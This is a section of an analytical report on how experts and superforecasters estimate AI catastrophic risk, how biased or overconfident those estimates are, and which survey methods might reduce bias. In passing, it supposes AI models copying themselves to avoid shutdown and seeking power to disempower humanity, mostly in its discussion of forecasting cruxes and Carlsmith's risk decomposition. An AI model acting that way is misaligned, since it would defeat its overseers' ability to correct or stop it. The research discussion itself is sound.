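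Critics outside the companies face a similar temptation. Someone who never wanted to work at an AI company, or never had an offer, gives up nothing by concluding that decent people should refuse such jobs. Safety organisations that take donations from AI company employees, or train people whom those companies later hire, have reasons to judge the companies more kindly. McLean's participants had raised this problem when they listed support for the leading companies among their community's mistakes.

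## Forecasting tournaments and tests of expert overconfidence

Accusations of bias are hard to test while nobody knows who is right about catastrophic risk. Forecasts of nearer events allow a partial check, because anyone can compare them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, including many who feared it. People who forecast short-term events well were about as worried about extinction as people who forecast them badly. Worried specialists and sceptical generalists argued for months, but neither group changed its views much.

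### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three errors that earlier research had often treated as one. People overestimate themselves when, for example, they expect to answer eight of ten questions correctly but answer only five. They overplace themselves when they wrongly think they did better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure that a belief is accurate. These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing that others did better.

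Overprecision matters most when an estimate of catastrophic risk is near 0% or 100%. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% is 99.9% sure there will be no catastrophe. Suppose the argument behind that figure has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and that the risk would be 10% if the argument is mistaken. The researcher's estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the original figure.

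The same doubt applies to predictions of near-certain catastrophe. If an argument implies a 99% risk, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is only 30%, the estimate should fall to about 92%. This drop of seven percentage points raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to nearly 8%.

The precision of a very low estimate is sometimes justified. Few people would object to a tiny probability that an asteroid or volcano will wipe out humanity this century, because a long geological record supports it. AI has no such record, so a very low estimate of AI risk has to rest on an argument, or on a comparison with other technologies that someone has to choose.

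The other two errors affect the dispute less directly. Developers who overestimate their team's ability to repair a dangerous model may set their risk estimate too low. Overplacement matters when equally informed people disagree. Someone who keeps an estimate of 0.1% after hearing a colleague's 20% is treating their own judgment as much better than the colleague's.

### How political experts explained their mistakes

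The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that experts can be badly overconfident. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue, did better than most of the experts.

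Tetlock found that the experts' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their political views, which made little difference. Experts who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did better than those who explained most events with one big theory. Both camps in the AI dispute include people with one big theory, so Tetlock's result doesn't favour either.

Experts who had been wrong seldom gave up their theories. Some said they had been wrong only about the date. Others said the predicted event had almost happened, or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Some defended their error, arguing that it was better to exaggerate a danger than to miss it.

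Any of these excuses can be true. They suggest motivated reasoning when people use them only after a forecast fails, since forecasts can also come true by luck. AI researchers can easily use the same excuses. Someone who predicted disaster by 2030 can move the date to 2035, and a sceptic surprised by a new model can call it a lucky breakthrough.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Tetlock later helped study superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about politics and economics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on threats to humanity for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed another team's work. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before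 the release of ChatGPT.

The organisers paid for accuracy where they could. For questions about dates after 2030, they scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a financial motive to persuade. Hadshar reports the median probabilities for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
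|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

In the forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from all causes, including war and disease, the medians were 6% among experts from all fields and 1% among superforecasters. The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is not directly comparable because it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

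The two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and less about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. These ratios are similar, though dividing medians gives only a rough comparison.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the gap. After the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

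The organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Ezra Karger and his co-authors describe "minimal convergence of beliefs" in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023). One participant suggested that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Others blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous strangers and often waited more than a week for a reply.

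Worry about AI seems to come partly from a general tendency to worry about catastrophes. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, even though working in AI gives no one a reason to exaggerate the danger from disease. The nuclear specialists' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was similar, at eight to one.

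Nuclear specialists differed from superforecasters by about the same factor as AI experts did, which commercial interests in AI can't explain. Selection is a better explanation, since people who already worry about a risk may be more likely to specialize in it. But both kinds of specialist gain professionally if others take their subject seriously, so the comparison doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Their forecasts may also differ from those of superforecasters because specialists know more about the subject.

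Selection also came from who joined and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Those who stayed through months of debate about existential risk may have differed from those who left.

Superforecasters have less career stake in whether AI is dangerous, but they too have a professional identity. They earned their reputation partly by predicting less dramatic outcomes than commentators did, usually by starting from how often similar events had happened. Accepting a high risk of extinction could mean accepting that this method fails on the most important question they have faced. They also have a stake in how good AI becomes at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters'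 predictions, objected to the word "bullish" as a description of their views on when AI would beat them.

Despite their low estimates, superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Critics could say that the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to engage properly with AI, so the Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

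Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

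If the two groups had treated each other as equally good judges, their estimates should have moved much closer together. Averaging 0.10% and 25% gives about 12.5%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8%. Neither group's median came near either figure.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that participants had engaged and had understood each other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why these sceptics remained sceptical, though it may explain the scepticism of some AI researchers.

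Disagreements about the next few years also explained little of the gap. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, would find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair with one person from each side, estimates differed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

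The answer to a question can greatly change one person's risk estimate without bringing two people closer to agreement. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, the team describes a worried participant who starts with a risk estimate of 25% and thinks a reassuring result has a 20% chance. The estimate would fall to 6.2% after that result and rise to 29.7% without it. But the two groups mostly chose different questions. The worried group's questions were about research into making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

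Long-term expectations separated the groups more clearly. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals leading to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better.

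The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, the sceptics, who had put the risk this century at 0.12%, clearly did not think AI was harmless. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

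This pattern fits a difference in worldview better than a wish to deny the danger. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Both starting points are comparisons with the past, and no one can calculate which comparison is right.

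A worldview can still serve a person's interests, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that motivated reasoning contributed. They also found that people in both groups expected to learn a great deal from whether their peers changed their minds. The researchers favor the explanation that people would take such changes as a sign of new evidence, but a wish to agree with their peers would produce the same answer. Distinguishing the two explanations would require showing participants that respected peers had changed their minds for reasons that contained no new evidence.

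### An audience at Harvard

An hour-long event changed some newcomers' views more than eight weeks of argument had changed the sceptics'. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

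Kestin and Soares adapted the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the mean rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

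| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less changed their estimates more, as we would expect if they were learning. The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise. But the newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing mainly one side's case from an experienced advocate. Their greater confidence might reflect understanding or overprecision. The fall among the self-described experts is based on only two people.

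The study can't show how AI researchers would respond. Only eight of the 89 people in the matched sample were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, and people who attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical. The sample also excludes about half of the roughly 180 people present. There was no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Soares also has a professional stake in the result, which Kestin and Soares don't list among the limitations. A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear either this talk or one by an equally skilled sceptic.

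### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

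| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But improvements in the same language models drove all four results, so they were far from independent and the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

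The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

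Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so neither the superforecasters' record nor the AI results can show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth.

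The Institute has since started a larger project with monthly surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and is due to run for three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. They make forecasts that the Institute can later check, and explain their reasons.

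The panel's early results are also a test of whether employment shapes beliefs. Of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. Economists were not systematically more sceptical of AI progress, nor were industry staff systematically more optimistic. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a strong effect inside those companies.

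About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. This is some evidence against the claim that all the experts are overconfident, but testing whether their ranges are wide enough requires comparing them with actual outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's ratings, made nine months apart, of how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. By spring 2026, experts had raised their average by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39, while the public's had barely changed. The superforecasters had started lower and ended close to the experts. The superforecasters' identity as cautious forecasters evidently didn't stop them from responding to evidence about AI progress.

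The panel's forecasts may still have been too low. In April and May, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8, before it closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

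### Whether the errors followed the stakes

Developers and safety researchers both gain if people expect AI to improve quickly. If stakes were the main source of error, forecasters in both groups should have predicted too much progress.

People worried about AI mostly did not do so in a survey by the newsletter AI Digest. Its 421 participants, three-quarters of whom put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI above 10%, forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the results.

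| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
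| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters underestimated five of the six measures of capability and revenue, though two of those misses were tiny. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They most clearly overestimated public worry about AI, perhaps because people who follow AI closely expect others to share their concerns.

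Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting nonprofit, came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked participants, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These are only the staff who chose to publish their names with their forecasts, so the whole staff may have done worse on average. All three predicted too much progress on their worst questions.

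AI progress was also slower at first than the group's best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had predicted. The scenario described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later revised this to about 75%. Overestimating the pace is the error one would expect given their stakes, and they reported it against their own interest.

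Their grading also shows how much a score can depend on the choice of comparison. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures, though someone protecting a reputation could have reported only the first.

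Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their AGI forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A steady wish to sound the alarm would not easily explain why the two pushed their forecasts back in 2025.

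The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

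The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. So a group with a professional interest in fast progress had underestimated it and had been overconfident in its forecast.

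The new dates also call for caution. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and it was partly guessing when it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said that some of the modelling might contain errors. The forecast also supports their call for a pause. However, in August the AI Futures Project had thought that Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much AI was speeding up their work, so the forecasters were not simply repeating a company's claims.

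Safety researchers don't always favour the earliest date. Anthropic has forecast very powerful AI by early 2027, but a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance at around 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Together, the errors give little support to the idea that stakes make forecasters exaggerate progress. They can't rule it out, because a bias can go unnoticed when events move in the same direction. Suppose an expert would have forecast a score of 50% without bias, but a wish to impress investors raised the forecast to 60%. If the result was 70%, the expert would look cautious and more accurate than unbiased colleagues. Something similar may have helped the tournament's experts on AI, since they also expected rapid change in hydrogen and were wrong.

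Errors in predicting AI progress are also weak evidence of errors in judging its danger. Someone may predict every benchmark correctly and still misjudge whether a very capable system would try to escape human control, or whether anyone could stop it.

### Why survival cannot settle the dispute

Forecasts of catastrophe are almost impossible to score. Suppose one researcher gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first gave that result a probability of 99.9% and the second 90%, so it was only 1.11 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would now favour the lower one by only 52.6% to 47.4%.

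An observer would need about 29 independent results of this kind to favour the lower forecast by 20 to one. If each covered a century, that would take 2,900 years. The tournament's deadlines are even less useful. If humanity survives to 2030, that result will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.0001% over the AI experts' 0.02% by a ratio of about 1.0002 to one.

If a catastrophe happens, the evidence will favour the 10% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 100 to one. But extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and people who had permanently lost control of the world might be unable to act on the result. Everyone able to check the result will therefore see evidence that slightly favours the lower forecast, even if the higher one was right.

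More extreme predictions of doom are easier to test. The table compares several forecasts with one of 0.1%.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Strength of evidence for 0.1% if none happens | Strength of evidence for the higher forecast if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| 80% | 5 to 1 | 800 to 1 |
| 99% | 100 to 1 | 990 to 1 |

If someone is 99% sure of a catastrophe by a given date, and the date passes without one, that counts heavily against their judgment, provided they don't move the date. An overconfident forecaster who is 99.9% sure of safety can keep a good record for as long as no catastrophe happens, because only a catastrophe could show that they were badly wrong.

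Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for distant outcomes are hard to find. Disputes about dates are easier to settle. Among members of the expert panel who assumed AGI would arrive this century, the median forecast was 2050, while Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI capable of automating white-collar work would exist before 2028. The definitions differ, but events by the end of 2027 will provide much more evidence about that disagreement than about anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

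## Ways of asking that could reduce the effect of stakes and identity

Better ways of asking can reduce the effect of stakes on risk estimates, but each addresses only part of a job's influence on an estimate. Anonymity helps with a researcher who privately puts the risk at 30% but says 5% at work, but not with a colleague who has sincerely come to believe 5% because it is comfortable. More careful reasoning might help the colleague, but neither method corrects for selection, because the same mix of people still answers. Several of these methods have produced measurable gains, mostly on questions whose answers could be checked. Nobody has shown that any of them makes an estimate of extinction risk more accurate.

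### Anonymous answers

The simplest remedy for strategic reporting is to prevent anyone from linking answers to people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, this limits the pressure to conform. Some pressure remains because participants still learn what most of their peers think. Publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones would at least show how much participants changed their answers.

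A promise of anonymity may not reassure someone in a team of six. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced a stronger protection, called randomised response, in 1965. In one version, each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they believe, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put catastrophic risk at 10% or more. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from employees who got heads. The other 10 points come from the half who got tails, so about 20% of the staff put the risk at 10% or more.

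A manager who learns that someone said "yes" can't tell whether the coin or the person produced the answer. But a "no" is always truthful, so this version protects only people with high estimates. At a safety organisation, where a low estimate may be the embarrassing one, the question should be whether the risk is below 10%. The coin also adds so much noise that, in this example, a survey would need six times as many people to be as precise as one in which everyone answered directly and honestly.

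### Prelec's truth serum

Anonymity removes a reason to mislead, but it gives no one a reason to be truthful. The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward truthful answers in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Their score has two parts:

score = ln(Aₖ ÷ Pₖ) + α × Σⱼ Aⱼ × ln(Yⱼ ÷ Aⱼ)

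Here k is the answer the respondent chose, and j runs over all possible answers. A is the share of people who chose an answer, P is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and Y is the respondent's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the constant α sets how much weight they get.

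Suppose researchers say whether they put catastrophic risk at 10% or more. They typically predict that 25% will say "yes", but 40% do. On the first part, everyone who said "yes" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and everyone who said "no" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. If α is 1, someone who predicted 25% loses 0.05 on the second part, and someone who predicted 10% loses 0.31.

The formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, and a respondent's best guess at such an answer is usually their own opinion. A researcher who believes the risk is high can treat that belief as evidence that others share it, and should therefore expect the view to be somewhat more common than a sceptic would. Everyone who reasons in this way expects their own true answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec's proof assumes a large group who start with the same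 expectations, treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's, and expect the others to answer honestly.

These assumptions fit AI researchers only loosely. Someone who has read several surveys of the field learns little from their own views about what others think, so they gain less by answering honestly. A few hundred people could also agree to give the same answer, which would make that answer surprisingly common and reward them all.

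Prelec and two colleagues tested the serum on questionable research practices, which scientists have good reason to hide. For a study published in 2012, they asked academic psychologists whether they had ever used ten such practices, and 2,155 responded anonymously. The control group heard that the researchers would donate to charity for each respondent. The truth serum group heard that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. The table shows the share who admitted to each of five practices.

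| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |

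The serum tended to raise admissions most for the practices that the psychologists found hardest to defend. After allowing for the fact that the team tested ten practices, only the differences for stopping early and for unexpected findings were clearly larger than chance. Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

The psychologists never saw the formula and were told only that it rewarded honesty and had been published in *Science*. The experiment shows that people admit more when they believe honesty is rewarded, even if they don't understand the scoring. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many similar schemes that followed Prelec's and finds that simple, intuitive ones are easier to test and apply.

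If the same holds for AI researchers, the serum should affect answers most where an estimate would embarrass the person who holds it. It might reveal a safety researcher who privately puts the risk at 1%, or a professor in a sceptical department who privately puts it at 40%. It would probably change little at a company whose leaders already discuss catastrophe in public.

Prelec's team also asked respondents to estimate what share of the psychologists who had used each practice would admit it. A survey of AI researchers could easily include a similar question. Suppose 30% of a company's staff say they put the risk at 10% or more, and staff on average think that only 60% of colleagues with such estimates would say so. Dividing 30% by 60% suggests that the true share is about half. The accuracy of this result depends on how well staff can judge one another's candour.

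### Predicting what other people will say

Reciprocal scoring is another way to reward people for answering questions that nobody can check. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate group. If they expect that group to work hard and judge well, their best strategy is to work out the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for being closest to the actual results, and another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts. In a control group, the organisers drew the winners at random.

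The median error score, where lower means smaller errors, was −0.53 in the group rewarded for matching reality, −0.52 in the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 in the control group. The two rewards worked about equally well on this measure. On a second measure, which scored people's full ranges as well as their central forecasts, rewarding agreement with the panel did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy but still better than the control group's lottery.

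Extinction risk is a harder case because the groups already know that they disagree. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 20% but knows that superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% would maximise the expected prize by answering about 0.4%, which would reflect the superforecasters' results rather than the researcher's own belief.

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may not report their true beliefs if they expect the other group to be biased. Their solution is to recruit a panel whose record is so strong that nobody has reason to expect bias. Superforecasters have that record on short-term political and economic questions, but they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Worried researchers could therefore reasonably expect them to be wrong about AI.

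Private information causes a similar problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they will all miss it, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. But if an engineer has seen an unreleased model fail a safety test, the other team can't look that up, so reciprocal scoring would reward the engineer for ignoring it.

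The method may work better for judging arguments than for judging the risk itself. Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on existential risk, also suggest having forecasters predict how others will rate an explanation's insight or a question's usefulness. A sceptic who doesn't accept a worried colleague's conclusion can still expect other people to find the explanation insightful.

### How a predicted vote became a probability

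A dispute in 2025 showed how easily people confuse a prediction of others' answers with a belief about the outcome itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would say in hindsight that each scenario best matched events. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The original report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

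*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* first raised the problem and compared it to an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote could have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than 55%.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal used invented numbers to show how much an expert's probability of rapid progress could differ from their probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

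The share of the panel who will choose "rapid" is yet another quantity. Suppose the expert expects 85% of members to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average of those shares, weighted by the probability of each case, is 35%. That is the best answer if the organisers score people by squared error, as they did here. If they used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

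| Question put to the same expert | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" most often? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (squared error) | 35% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (plain error) | 20% |

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

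Confusing a prediction of the panel's answers with a probability of the outcome matters even more when people suspect one another of bias. A sceptic might give rapid progress a 10% chance but predict that 50% of the panel will choose "rapid", because they think the panel is full of enthusiasts. Someone who read the 50% as the sceptic's own probability of rapid progress would count the sceptic as an enthusiast.

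The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report. Its staff defended the question itself because they can eventually score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was. They also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed. He suggested asking people directly for the probability, then adding separate questions about the panel that the organisers can score. This approach would also suit questions about catastrophic risk, because the gap between a person's own estimate and their prediction for the group shows how unusual they think their view is.

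### Splitting the question into steps

People affected by motivated reasoning already report what they believe, so a remedy has to change how they think. One approach is to divide a vague question into smaller ones. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, did this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI agents would become feasible by 2070, then estimated five further steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build such agents, 40% that safe ones would be much harder to build, 65% that some would seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this would disempower humanity, and 95% that this would be a catastrophe. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

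Splitting a question into parts improves some estimates and worsens others. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed 15 estimation problems from earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy on the nine that involved extreme and uncertain quantities, but not on the other six. Extinction risk is also uncertain, so splitting may help there too. However, their problems concerned quantities with known answers, while Carlsmith was estimating the probability of a unique event.

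The choice of steps can also favour one side. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the risk is 26%. If safety requires six things to go right, with the same chances, the risk is 74%. Both lists may look reasonable, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can pick the one that gives it without noticing. A survey could randomly assign respondents to one of the two lists and measure how much their risk estimates differ.

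Even when splitting a question doesn't reduce bias, it can show where people disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and 10% assuming rapid progress.

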